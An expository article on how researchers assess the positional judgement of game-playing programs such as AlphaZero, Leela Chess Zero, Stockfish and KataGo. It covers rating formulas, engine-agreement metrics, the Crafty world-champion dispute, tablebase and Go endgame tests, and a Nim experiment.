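# Assessing the Positional Understanding of Learned Game-Playing Systems

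## What is positional understanding, and why do wins not measure it?

In chess, Go and similar board games, positional understanding is the ability to judge who stands better, and why, in positions that short calculation does not settle. Chess manuals usually treat it as a separate skill from calculation. Whether a machine can have it became a practical question when programs began to learn games instead of following rules of play that people wrote. The best known of these programs are AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017; Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero for chess; and KataGo, a Go program of the same family. All three play better than any human. Their wins show that they pick good moves, but not how much of their success comes from judging positions well rather than calculating further than the opponent, or what their judgements are based on.

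### Positional and tactical judgement

In one chess position, White has a king on e3, a knight on c5 and pawns on a3, b4, d4, e5, f4, g3 and h4. Black has a king on e7, a bishop on c8 and pawns on a6, b5, d5, e6, f7, g6 and h5. Material is level, since players count a knight and a bishop as worth about three pawns each. White's only two captures give up the knight for a pawn, and Black has no captures. Looking a few moves ahead does not reveal a win for either side, but an experienced player would much rather have White. This preference is a positional judgement. Black's bishop moves diagonally, so it stays on squares of one colour, and all seven Black pawns stand on that colour and block it. Its only two moves lead to squares that the knight attacks. White's pawns all stand on the other colour, where the bishop cannot attack them, and no Black pawn can ever drive the knight away.

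If the bishop were on b7 instead, with White to move, the knight could capture it without loss. That position is tactical, meaning that a short forcing sequence of moves decides it. A player can find the right move without knowing the difference between good and bad bishops.

Whether a position can be settled by calculation or has to be judged depends on the player. A player who calculates thirty moves ahead can settle many positions that a weaker calculator has to judge, which is why machines' positional understanding is hard to assess.

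### Evaluation and search

Chess programs, or engines, combine evaluation, which scores how good a position is for one side, with search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) traces this combination to Claude Shannon's 1950 formulation of computer chess, in which the program follows many continuations, evaluates the positions at their ends, and chooses the move that is best, assuming the opponent also replies as well as possible. Engines traditionally express evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. By the conversion formula of the chess site Lichess, an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns corresponds to a winning chance of roughly 57 to 61 per cent.

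Search can substitute for judgement. Suppose an engine's evaluation only counted pieces. The engine would find the capture on b7 with one move of search. It would initially rate the first position as equal, but a deep enough search might reach the point where Black runs short of useful moves and loses a pawn. The engine would then favour White, as the experienced player does, even though nothing in its program represents a blocked bishop.

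### How AlphaZero and Leela choose a move

AlphaZero has no evaluation written by programmers. A neural network takes in the position and produces two outputs: the policy, a probability for each legal move, and the value, a forecast of the game's result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela, following AlphaZero, uses the two in a Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds up a tree of continuations one position at a time. At each step it walks down the tree from the current position, picking at every branch the move with the highest priority, until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. In its basic form the priority of a move is

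priority = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position in which the choice arises, n is the number of visits to the move itself, and c sets the weight on exploration. An unvisited move with a probability of 30 per cent gets ten times the exploration bonus of one with 3 per cent. As visits accumulate the bonus shrinks and the average value counts for more. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

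The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, at first with random moves. Each position gives two training targets, one for the policy and one for the value. If the search gave 450 of its 600 visits to one move, training pushes the policy towards 75 per cent for that move. It also pushes the value towards the game's final result. A better network improves the search, which then produces better targets for training the next network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that training for chess took about nine hours, though on thousands of Google's specialised chips, and that the program first outperformed Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, after four.

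This way of training makes judgement harder to separate from calculation. The policy learns to predict the result of a search, so its immediate output for a position partly reflects earlier calculation. The same could be true of a grandmaster's first impression.

### Stockfish, and the engines that lead in 2026

Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, used the older approach. Until 2020 it combined a handcrafted evaluation with alpha–beta search. The evaluation was a sum of named terms such as material, mobility and king safety. The search follows Shannon's scheme but skips continuations that cannot change the choice of move. Because the sum was quick to compute, the engine could examine tens of millions of positions a second.

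Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small "efficiently updatable" neural network, in 2020. A move changes only a few squares, so the program adjusts its earlier computation instead of starting again, and the network runs fast enough on an ordinary processor to keep the search wide. Stockfish used both handcrafted and neural evaluation for three years, until the developers deleted the handcrafted code in July 2023. They described the engine as fully neural network-based when they announced version 16.1.

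Stockfish's network learned much of its evaluation from Leela. The Stockfish team trained version 18 with over 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data. For version 19, released in September 2026, they had a strong Leela network rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. So when the two engines agree about a position, their evaluations are not independent evidence.

Stockfish is the leading chess engine. In the final of the 2026 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest between engines, it beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as its twelfth season title in a row. Leela, the usual runner-up, lost the 2025 final by 57.5 to 42.5, but it won the championship in 2019 and 2020 and has beaten Stockfish in other TCEC events, including a cup final in 2023.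 Both engines now evaluate positions with neural networks, so the old contrast between learned and handcrafted evaluation no longer applies at the top level. They still differ mainly in that Stockfish combines a small network with an enormous search, while Leela combines a large network with a modest one.

### What a rating measures

The usual summary of playing strength is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their average score against each other, with a draw counting as half a point. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A per game is

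E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 rating points, the exponent is −0.25, the power of ten is about 0.56, and A should score 0.64 per game, or 64 points from 100 games. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so a rating has meaning only within one pool of players under one set of conditions.

The formula does not account for how a player finds its moves, so more calculation can raise a rating while the network stays the same. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. It tests a single Leela network in two ways, both without a tree search. The network rated 2374 when it played the move with the highest policy probability, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the one with the best value. The second method looks one move ahead and takes about twenty times as much computation. Part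 of the 92-point difference may come from the value output being better trained than the policy, but all of the knowledge was in the network from the start.

Ratings also depend on opponents and time limits. Sandmann and colleagues had another Leela network play on Lichess, also without search. It reached 2306 in bullet and 2099 in blitz, a slower format that gives each player a few minutes. The network's judgement was the same in both, but its human opponents benefit from more time, while a network that answers at once does not. Lichess also keeps a separate rating pool for each speed, and it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the gap.

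Faster hardware improves a program's play by letting it search more positions. Stockfish 18 can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful machines. On an old laptop it examines far fewer and plays worse, even though it evaluates each position the same way.

### The 2018 match

One match seems to avoid this problem, because the winner searched far less than the loser. Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 TCEC season, which still used a handcrafted evaluation. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It searched about 60 thousand positions a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the preliminary report, gives 80 thousand and 70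 million, so the gap was close to a thousandfold both times. AlphaZero also won matches that started from common human openings, matches against a newer development version of Stockfish, and matches against a version with a strong opening book.

AlphaZero's margin was smaller than its ratio of wins to losses suggests. It scored 574.5 points out of 1,000, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Stockfish's developers report gains of up to 46 and 44 Elo points for their two latest releases, under different test conditions.

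The argument from the match is that AlphaZero must have judged positions better than its opponent, because it won while examining a thousandth as many. This assumes that an engine's strength comes from how well it judges positions and how many it examines.

One objection is that the two programs ran on different hardware. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores and four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. Silver and colleagues say each TPU was roughly as fast as an NVIDIA Titan V, a commercially available graphics card. AlphaZero ran a large network to evaluate each position, while Stockfish computed a quick sum, so "positions per second" counts very unequal amounts of work.

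This objection is right about efficiency, because the match does not show that AlphaZero would have won with equal computing power. It is weaker against the claim about judgement. The TPUs made AlphaZero faster, but even with them it searched only a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, so each position must have contributed more to the choice of move.

But that could happen in several ways. The value may have been a better forecast than the handcrafted sum, which is the argument's conclusion. Or the policy may have kept the search away from bad moves that Stockfish had to spend positions refuting, in which case the advantage came from choosing which moves to search. The network may also have recognised tactical patterns without playing them out. The match score combines all of these effects, over positions of every kind.

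A cleaner comparison keeps the search program and changes only the network. Monroe and colleagues did this with two Leela networks of almost equal size, an older design with 195 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a new one with 191 million. The new network made the full engine more than 100 Elo points stronger at each of several time controls. This gain did come from the network, but the new network was also much better at tactics. When each network played its first choice without search, the new one solved 93.5 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles and the old one solved 82.1 per cent. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from positional judgement.

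Stockfish now wins most of its matches against Leela while examining many more positions, but this doesn't show that it judges them worse than Leela does. Its search and its evaluation have both changed since 2018, and a match result reflects only their combined effect.

### Five meanings of "understanding"

Positional understanding is hard to assess partly because "understanding" can mean any of five things. A program could understand a position in one sense but not another, so each sense needs its own test. The blocked bishop on c8 can illustrate all five.

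In the simplest sense, positional understanding means accurate judgement, so the engine's evaluation should favour White by about the right amount. Testing this requires a standard of correctness, such as a proven result or a stronger player's opinion. The most common measure is how often a program picks the same move as a trusted engine. But an evaluation can be accurate even when its basis is poor, and the piece-counting engine would pass such a test if it searched deeply.

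Understanding may also mean representing the relevant features, so that the network's internal activity differs between positions with blocked bishops and positions with free ones. No record of moves can establish this, and researchers have to measure the activity itself.

A network might carry this information without using it. An engine that uses it should avoid an exchange of pieces specifically because the exchange would leave it with the blocked bishop. Sandmann and colleagues found many chess puzzles in which the right move ranks first at an intermediate stage of Leela's computation, but Leela finally plays a different move. To test whether an engine uses the feature, an experimenter has to change it, in the position or inside the network, and see whether the choice of move changes too.

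An engine's judgement may also fail in unfamiliar positions. An engine trained on thousands of positions with blocked bishops in ordinary pawn formations may misjudge one in a formation that never arose in its training games. Ordinary matches seldom reveal this, because they start from common openings and both players steer towards familiar positions.

Finally, people often expect someone who understands a thing to be able to pass it on. As Press and Golubev point out, an engine's evaluation shows which move it ranks highest but not the chess ideas behind that ranking. To test whether the understanding can be passed on, researchers can check whether a human player judges new positions with blocked bishops better after studying the engine's games, or an explanation that someone has drawn from them.

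## What does agreement with another engine prove?

Comparing a program with a stronger engine, called the reference engine, is an easy way to test its judgement, and it works on any player that produces moves. But a high score can mean several things, partly because the usual scores measure different quantities.

### Four scores and one example

Move agreement is the share of positions in which a player chooses the reference engine's first choice. Average centipawn loss measures how much the player's moves cost, according to the same engine:

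average loss = (1/T) × Σ [e(best move) − e(move played)]

where T is the number of positions and e is the reference engine's evaluation from the point of view of the side to move. Haworth, Biswas and Regan (2015), in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, call this quantity the average difference rather than the average error, because the mistake may be the reference engine's.

Suppose the reference engine rates three moves in every test position at +0.32, +0.31 and +0.30 pawns, and a fourth, a blunder, at −2.00. A player who always picks the +0.31 move has 0 per cent agreement and loses 1 centipawn a move. A player who picks the best move 95 per cent of the time and otherwise blunders has 95 per cent agreement and loses an average of 11.6 centipawns a move (0.05 × 232). Move agreement therefore ranks the second player far above the first, even though the second blunders about twice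 in a 40-move game. Marcus (2026) points out in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* that such a player would never seriously challenge a competent opponent.

One variant, equal-value matching, also counts any move that the reference engine rates exactly equal to its first choice. This matters because some engines choose at random which of several equal moves to list first. The player's move in the example still doesn't count, because the engine rates it one centipawn lower.

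Average loss measures the overall size of a player's mistakes but not how they are spread across moves. A player who gives up 11.6 centipawns on every move has the same average as the blunderer, but the steady loss looks like slightly poor positional judgement, while the occasional blunder looks like a tactical oversight.

Rank correlation compares how two engines order all the moves in a position. Kendall's version is the share of move pairs that the engines order the same way minus the share they order differently. Four moves make six pairs. An engine that swaps the +0.32 and +0.31 moves orders five pairs correctly and one wrongly, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. An engine that swaps the +0.30 move and the blunder also scores 0.67, although those moves are 230 centipawns apart. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) uses a measure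 that accounts for both the size of each error and the move's rank. It adds up the centipawn errors of a ranked list of suggested moves, dividing the error of the move in place i by log₂(1 + i), so a mistake in third place counts half as much as an equal one in first place.

The last of the usual scores, correlation of evaluations, compares the numbers that two engines give to a set of positions. It ignores constant bias, so an engine that always overrates White by half a pawn correlates perfectly with the reference. It also depends heavily on the sample. If one side is a rook ahead in half of the positions, an engine that only counts pieces will correlate well. A test of positional judgement therefore needs positions with equal material.

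### The dispute over Crafty

The best-known argument about these scores concerns human players. In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) compared fourteen world champions who mostly never met. They had Crafty, an open-source engine, evaluate more than 37,000 positions from the championship matches of 1886 to 2006. Crafty searched 12 plies deep (a ply is one move by one side). José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss. Vladimir Kramnik came first when Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions.

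Crafty was rated about 2620, while recent champions have been rated around 2800. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method only measured which champion played most like Crafty. Crafty itself would rank first by definition, and a much stronger engine might rank near the bottom. In one of Riis's examples, Bobby Fischer captured on h5 with a rook against Bent Larsen. Riis considered this the only move that led to a clear win, but Crafty rated it 0.41 pawns below another move. In another, Garry Kasparov played a crushing bishop move to h6 against Nigel Short in 2001, which Crafty rated more than two pawns below its own choice and outside its top twenty. When a weaker engine disagrees with a stronger player, either may be wrong, but the score always counts the disagreement against the player.

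Riis also raised a problem that a stronger engine would not solve. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play. A player may prefer one because it sets a particular opponent harder problems, but that does not make it objectively better. Many quiet middlegame positions are probably drawn, so small differences between moves there may have no correct value. A tester can know for certain which moves keep the result only in endgames with few pieces, where tablebases hold proven results.

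Guid and Bratko answered the complaint about strength with a calculation, which ChessBase published alongside Riis's review. Let p be the probability that a player finds the best move, q the probability that the engine does, and n the number of inferior moves. If mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the inferior moves, the player's measured agreement is

p′ = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n

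If an engine finds the best move 70 per cent of the time and each position has ten inferior moves, players who find the best move in 90, 80 and 70 per cent of positions will agree with the engine in 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 per cent of them. These figures understate each player's accuracy, but their order is right. The formula preserves the order whenever q is greater than 1/(n + 1), which in this example means the engine does better than guessing among eleven moves.

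The argument depends on mistakes being independent. If the weakest of the three players is an exact copy of the engine, its agreement is 100 per cent. The strongest player cannot get above 80 per cent, because that player and the engine can both be right in at most 70 per cent of positions and can make the same mistake in at most 10 per cent, so agreement ranks the weakest player above the strongest. The important question about Crafty was therefore whether its mistakes resembled those of some champions more than others, which is separate from how strong it was.

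Guid and Bratko returned to the dispute in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* (2011), which also draws on a 2008 study with Aritz Pérez. They varied Crafty's search from 2 to 12 plies and repeated the analysis with three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. With every engine and at every depth, Capablanca scored better than a control group of other champions, Max Euwe scored worse than the group, and Wilhelm Steinitz came last. The order of players with similar scores was less stable. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov, Rybka 3 ranked them the other way round, and Fischer did much better under Rybka 3. Guid and Bratko concluded that an engine's style can affect the ranking, but only to a limited extent.

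This is a good answer to the claim that Crafty was too weak, at least for players whose scores are far apart. It answers the worry about style less well, because all four engines searched in similar ways and used handcrafted evaluations, so they could share a preference for Capablanca's kind of chess. Haworth and colleagues note as a general limitation that engines are not fully independent and tend to make the same mistakes. They agree that Crafty's analysis was enough to rank the champions accurately, but not to rate them.

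A single engine's evaluation is poor evidence. Guid and Bratko had ten engine versions evaluate a position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, each with a 12-ply search. The evaluations ranged from −0.35 to +0.20, so the engines disagreed about who stood better.

### Engines that learned from each other

Independence is a bigger problem for Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, the two engines that testers would most like to compare. Stockfish has used Leela's data since June 2021, when Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had adopted a network trained on it. For version 14, the Stockfish developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Leela's share then grew until, for Stockfish 19, all the data was rescored with Leela's evaluations.

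If Leela overrates a certain kind of blocked position, training Stockfish's network on Leela's evaluations pushes it towards the same mistake. In a comparison of the two engines, the shared mistake will then look like confirmation. Stockfish still does its own search, which can correct an inherited mistake if the consequences appear within the moves it examines. Mistakes about long-term features are the hardest to correct this way because their consequences may lie beyond those moves. Agreement between the engines is therefore weakest as evidence of positional judgement.

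A tester could instead use a Stockfish version from before June 2021. It would be more independent of Leela but also weaker, and its disagreements would be harder to interpret. Lack of independence was not a problem in AlphaZero's 2018 match, because Stockfish's evaluation was handcrafted at the time. When the two engines favoured the same side, they had reached that judgement independently.

### Easy positions

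When a position has only one legal move, every player agrees with every engine. Recaptures and other obvious moves have nearly the same effect. If half of the positions in a test have a move that everyone finds, a player who agrees with the reference engine in only 30 per cent of the others still scores 65 per cent overall.

Guid and Bratko found that the champions' rate of best moves rose strongly with the gap between the engine's evaluations of its top two moves. Kramnik, Fischer and Alexander Alekhine had the highest rates, but they also faced positions with large gaps. Capablanca came next even though his gaps were the smallest on average, which counts in his favour. But his positions were also simpler than most other champions', which helps to explain his low average loss. Neither the rate of best moves nor the average loss can be interpreted without knowing what positions the player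 faced.

Old games show how far this effect can go. Haworth and colleagues cite an analysis with Stockfish 3 of an 1889 game in which the master Weiss matched the engine on all 26 moves from the 8th to the 33rd. Walter Browne did the same over 23 moves in 1980. Neither could have had help from a strong engine, and their agreement with Stockfish doesn't show that they played at its level. A model that accounts for every available move suggests the simpler explanation that these games were unusually forcing.

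In quiet positions, several moves are often within a few centipawns of each other, and the reference engine's first choice may change with a slightly longer search. Move agreement is then mostly chance, even though these are the positions where positional judgement matters most.

### Ratings from the quality of moves

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) tried to correct for the difficulty of positions by using the evaluations of all reasonable moves. They collected games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings, in groups from 1600 to 2700, and used Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 moves in each position to a depth of 13. They excluded repeated positions, the first eight moves of each game, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. Each group contained at least 5,000 moves.

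They then fitted a model of an imperfect player to each group. The model gives every move a probability:

p_i = p_0^(1/y_i), where y_i = exp(−(δ_i / s)^c)

Here p_0 is the probability of the engine's first choice, δ_i is how far move i falls short of that choice, and the probabilities add up to 1. The sensitivity parameter s is smaller for players who notice smaller differences between moves. The consistency parameter c governs how reliably a player avoids poor moves.

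In the earlier example with four moves, the model, with values fitted for each rating, predicts that a player rated 2700 would choose the +0.32 move about 42 per cent of the time and a player rated 1600 about 41 per cent, so agreement there is almost no evidence of skill. If the best move is worth +0.30 and the only two alternatives are worth 0.00, the predictions are 73 and 61 per cent. The choice now distinguishes the players, because the difference in value between the moves is large enough to matter but small enough for weaker players to miss.

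The averages for games from 2006 to 2009 rise and fall with rating roughly as expected:

| Elo rating | Agreement with Rybka 3 | Average loss in pawns, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The results for the 1970s and 1990s were similar at equal ratings, so Regan and Haworth concluded that Elo ratings had not inflated. They estimated Rybka's strength at this depth to be between 2650 and 2700, so the engine was no stronger than the best group of players it was used to measure. That fits Guid and Bratko's claim that a reference engine can rank players of its own strength.

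These figures are the best evidence that agreement tracks playing strength, but they also show that it is a coarse measure. A difference of 1,100 Elo points corresponds to only 13 percentage points of agreement, or about 80 Elo points per percentage point. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) argues for rating moves partly because a professional may play only 50 games a year, but each game contains many moves. If 30 moves from each game count, a year provides 1,500 moves, and the standard error of the agreement rate is about 1.3 percentage points, or roughly 100 Elo points. For a single game, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, most of the 13-point difference between the 1600 and 2700 groups.

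The ratings also mix all kinds of positions. A player could score well by calculating accurately, by judging well, or both, so a rating based on moves separates positional understanding from calculation no better than a rating based on results.

### Centipawns and expected scores

The losses in the table are scaled because a centipawn varies in value. A player who slips from +5 to +4 pawns has probably kept a winning position, while a slip from 0 to −1 may spoil a draw. In more than 150,000 games, Regan and Haworth found that the raw average loss grew steadily as the position became less balanced. To compensate, they weighted each small change in evaluation by 1/(1 + x), where x is the distance from equality in pawns. On this scale, the slip from 0 to −1 counts as ln 2, or 0.69, and the slip from +5 to +4 as ln(6/5), or 0.18.

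Haworth and colleagues give several possible reasons for the pattern. People may notice only relative differences. Players who are ahead may also avoid complicated lines to reduce their risk, in which case their supposed errors are sensible decisions. Finally, the engine may identify a win more clearly in a position that is already decisive, which exaggerates how much worse every other move is.

Scale matters even more when the two engines report different quantities. Leela's value output gives the probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Converting centipawns into expected scores requires a curve fitted to games, and the curve depends on who played them, because a one-pawn advantage wins more often between strong engines than between beginners. Two engines can therefore appear to disagree only because the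 tester used the wrong curve. Expected scores also don't distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing, since both come out at 0.5. Comparing how the engines order a set of positions avoids the conversion but does not measure the size of an advantage.

### Predicting human moves

Some programs are designed to match people's moves instead of engines' moves. Maia Chess, the best-known project, trains networks to predict the move that a human player of a given rating would choose, including common mistakes. Its latest model, Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, predicted 57.1 per cent of the moves in a test set of 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess. The set excludes the first ten moves of each game and moves that players made when short of time.

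In October 2026 Marcus compared Maia-3 with Allie 2.0, a much larger model, and with his own program, Chessbook-1. On 28,000 positions from games played the month before, Allie 2.0 predicted 57.5 per cent of the moves and the other two each predicted 57.3 per cent, a statistical tie. A version of Stockfish limited to each player's rating matched only 24 to 40 per cent, so weakening a strong engine evidently does not make it choose moves as people do.

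These figures measure how closely a model matches human play, not how good the moves are. If players at a certain level usually make an exchange that leaves them with a blocked bishop, the right prediction is the exchange, however bad it is. The figures can mislead when set beside those for agreement with engines, since Maia-3's 57 per cent and the 56 per cent for a player rated 2700 look alike but are measured against quite different references. Maia-3's accuracy rises from 48.1 per cent for players rated 600 to 1000 to 62.6 per cent for those above 2600, perhaps because strong players more often settle on the same good moves.

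Krishnan and Martens show, despite weaknesses in their scoring, that the choice of reference can change a result substantially. They took seven simple patterns, such as giving check or attacking two pieces at once, from PAL, a 1992 program that learns chess patterns from examples. They adapted these into rules that suggest moves and tested them on 325,830 positions from Lichess games. All seven rules did worse than random moves when measured against Stockfish 14, but five did better than random when measured against a Maia model that imitates beginners. They concluded that the rules resemble a beginner's play. The scoring has two weaknesses. Each rule was scored only where it applied, while the random moves covered every position, and forced mates received an arbitrary large value that could dominate the averages.

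### When agreement is useful evidence

Agreement with a reference engine is most useful for comparing two players on the same positions, when the engine is unrelated to both. Many of the engine's mistakes then affect both players equally. The comparison is even easier to interpret when the players differ in only one respect. For instance, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compares the network and handcrafted evaluations of a single version of Stockfish, so neither the search nor the hardware can explain the differences between them.

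To test judgement rather than calculation, the tester also has to limit the player's search and choose suitable positions. The reference engine can help with the choice because, as Haworth and colleagues point out, some moves rise or fall in an engine's ranking as it searches deeper. A move that becomes best only at great depth probably depends on a long calculation, so the tester should prefer positions where the best move ranks first early and stays there. The piece-counting engine from the previous section is a good control. If a program agrees with the reference engine 55 per cent of the time, and the piece-counting engine agrees 50 per cent of the time with the same amount of search, better evaluation accounts for at most a small part of the program's score.

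Disagreement with another engine is stronger evidence of poor judgement than agreement is of good judgement, provided the other engine is independent, much stronger, and doesn't change its evaluation with deeper search. If a program's moves repeatedly lose half a pawn in quiet positions by that engine's evaluation, the program almost certainly misjudges those positions. If its moves match the engine's, it may have good judgement, or it may have chosen them for poor reasons.

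Sometimes researchers want to measure agreement itself. In one study, researchers taught grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero and scored them by whether they found AlphaZero's moves. The test was whether the players had learned AlphaZero's ideas, so it did not matter whether those moves were the best ones.

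## Can an evaluation be checked without a stronger player?

Comparing a program with a reference engine requires an engine that judges positions better than the program does, and no such engine exists for the best programs. Two other checks don't require a stronger player. The first uses positions whose result has been proved, so a tester can look up whether the program is right. The second uses pairs of positions that must have the same value. If a program evaluates them differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong, even when nobody knows the true value.

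### How tablebases are built

A tablebase builder works backwards from finished games. For king and rook against king, a program first lists every legal position and marks the checkmates as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program repeats this until nothing changes, and the unmarked positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the builder has to solve those first.

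The size of the tables limits the method. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that the seven-piece tables of the time needed more than a hundred terabytes of storage. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a later Lichess post by revoof, announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had finished the first free seven-piece set. Work on eight-piece tables was under way in 2024.

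### Leela against proven results

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela on every position of nine endings with three or four pieces, except those where all moves lead to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. They tested a strong network and a weak one that had received only 60 updates from a random start. Each network played its policy's first choice without search, and then used a search of 400 simulations, each of which adds about one position to the search tree.

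The six four-piece endings contain 20.6 million test positions. The counts of mistakes give these rates:

| Network | No search | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak one made with it. Training reduced the network's mistakes without search by a factor of 43, which is good evidence that its own judgement of these endings improved. The absolute rates are harder to interpret. The weak network had barely started to learn and still chose correctly nine times out of ten, so many of the positions must be easy.

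With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endings and 714 in the four-piece ones, 423 of them in king and pawn against king and pawn. Without search, it was weak in queen against rook. Only 3.4 per cent of positions in that ending are draws, but the network chose a losing move in about 2 per cent of them, compared with 0.25 per cent for the ending as a whole.

Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by decision depth. For a won position, this is the number of plies to checkmate. For a drawn one, it is the number of plies to the slowest checkmate that a wrong move would allow. In queen against rook, 400 simulations removed every mistake at low decision depths. The bare network erred most at depths that few positions share, which suggests it had learned common kinds of position better than rare ones. Confirming this would require counting how often each kind came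 up in Leela's training games.

In one position that Leela failed, moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, while moving it to c3 only draws. On a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), Leela's value output was 0.91 for c3 and 0.85 for d3. The search kept choosing c3 until it had run about 12,000 simulations. In another position, the policy narrowly ranked the winning pawn move first, but the value output was higher for a king move that draws, and searches of up to 1,600 simulations switched from the winning move to the drawing one. A small search can therefore make a decision worse when its evaluations are poor.

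Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, extended the test to Stockfish 15.1 and to samples of five-piece endings. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32 per cent of won positions and 1.07 per cent of drawn ones, compared with 1.47 and 1.67 per cent for Stockfish. Leela did better in most four-piece endings and Stockfish in most five-piece ones. They set both engines to a rating of 2850. Stockfish limits its rating by deliberately choosing weaker moves, so Stockfish's results may understate its judgement.

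Some of the mistakes would surprise a human player. With queen and rook against a single pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87 per cent of the positions Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5 per cent of those it played correctly. People rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn. When Sadmine and colleagues repeated four of the endings with a search of 400 positions, both engines improved greatly and the gap between them narrowed.

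### Solved positions in Go

A game of Go does not simplify as it goes on, because players add stones instead of removing pieces, so nobody can build tablebases for it. Some late endgames, however, split into regions that do not affect each other. A solver can analyse each region separately and combine the results exactly. (Hex is another source of proof, since researchers have solved it on small boards.)

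*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) uses 120 Go positions in which White can win by half a point. Playing White against KataGo, the exact solver won all 120. With the sides swapped and 100 simulations a move, KataGo won 109 and lost 11. In one position only a single move wins. KataGo failed to find it in a search of 200,000 positions and put its chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent, when the true figure is 100. The positions come from puzzles composed by mathematicians, so they are probably harder than ordinary endgames, and the failure rate does not apply to normal play.

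### Nim, a game with a simple solution

In Nim, a player may remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation shows who is winning. Write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, any move that makes all the counts even wins. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

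| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three counts are odd. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, because leaving 2 (0010 in binary) makes all the counts even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and compared it with this solution. With five heaps, the value output eventually distinguished won positions from lost ones 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was just over 60 per cent with six heaps and about 50 per cent with seven, which is no better than guessing. In the position above, the policy gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight counters, which loses. A search of more than four million simulations tried the winning move only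 about nine times. Yet in the opening position of the same game, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the policy gave 97.9 per cent to the winning move.

Zhou and Riis blame parity, whether a count is odd or even. A chess player who sees only part of the board can still make a reasonable guess about who stands better, but a Nim player can infer nothing about the result from the visible heaps if one large enough heap is hidden. A network that learns by improving rough guesses therefore has no useful guess to start from.

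Two control experiments support this explanation, though not equally well. The first replaced the five-heap network with a plain table that stored a separate entry for each position. The policy's accuracy roughly doubled, but the value's did not improve. The second changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, and the program learned the right strategy within ten rounds of training. But the right strategy in that version is always to take one counter, which makes it a much easier game in every respect.

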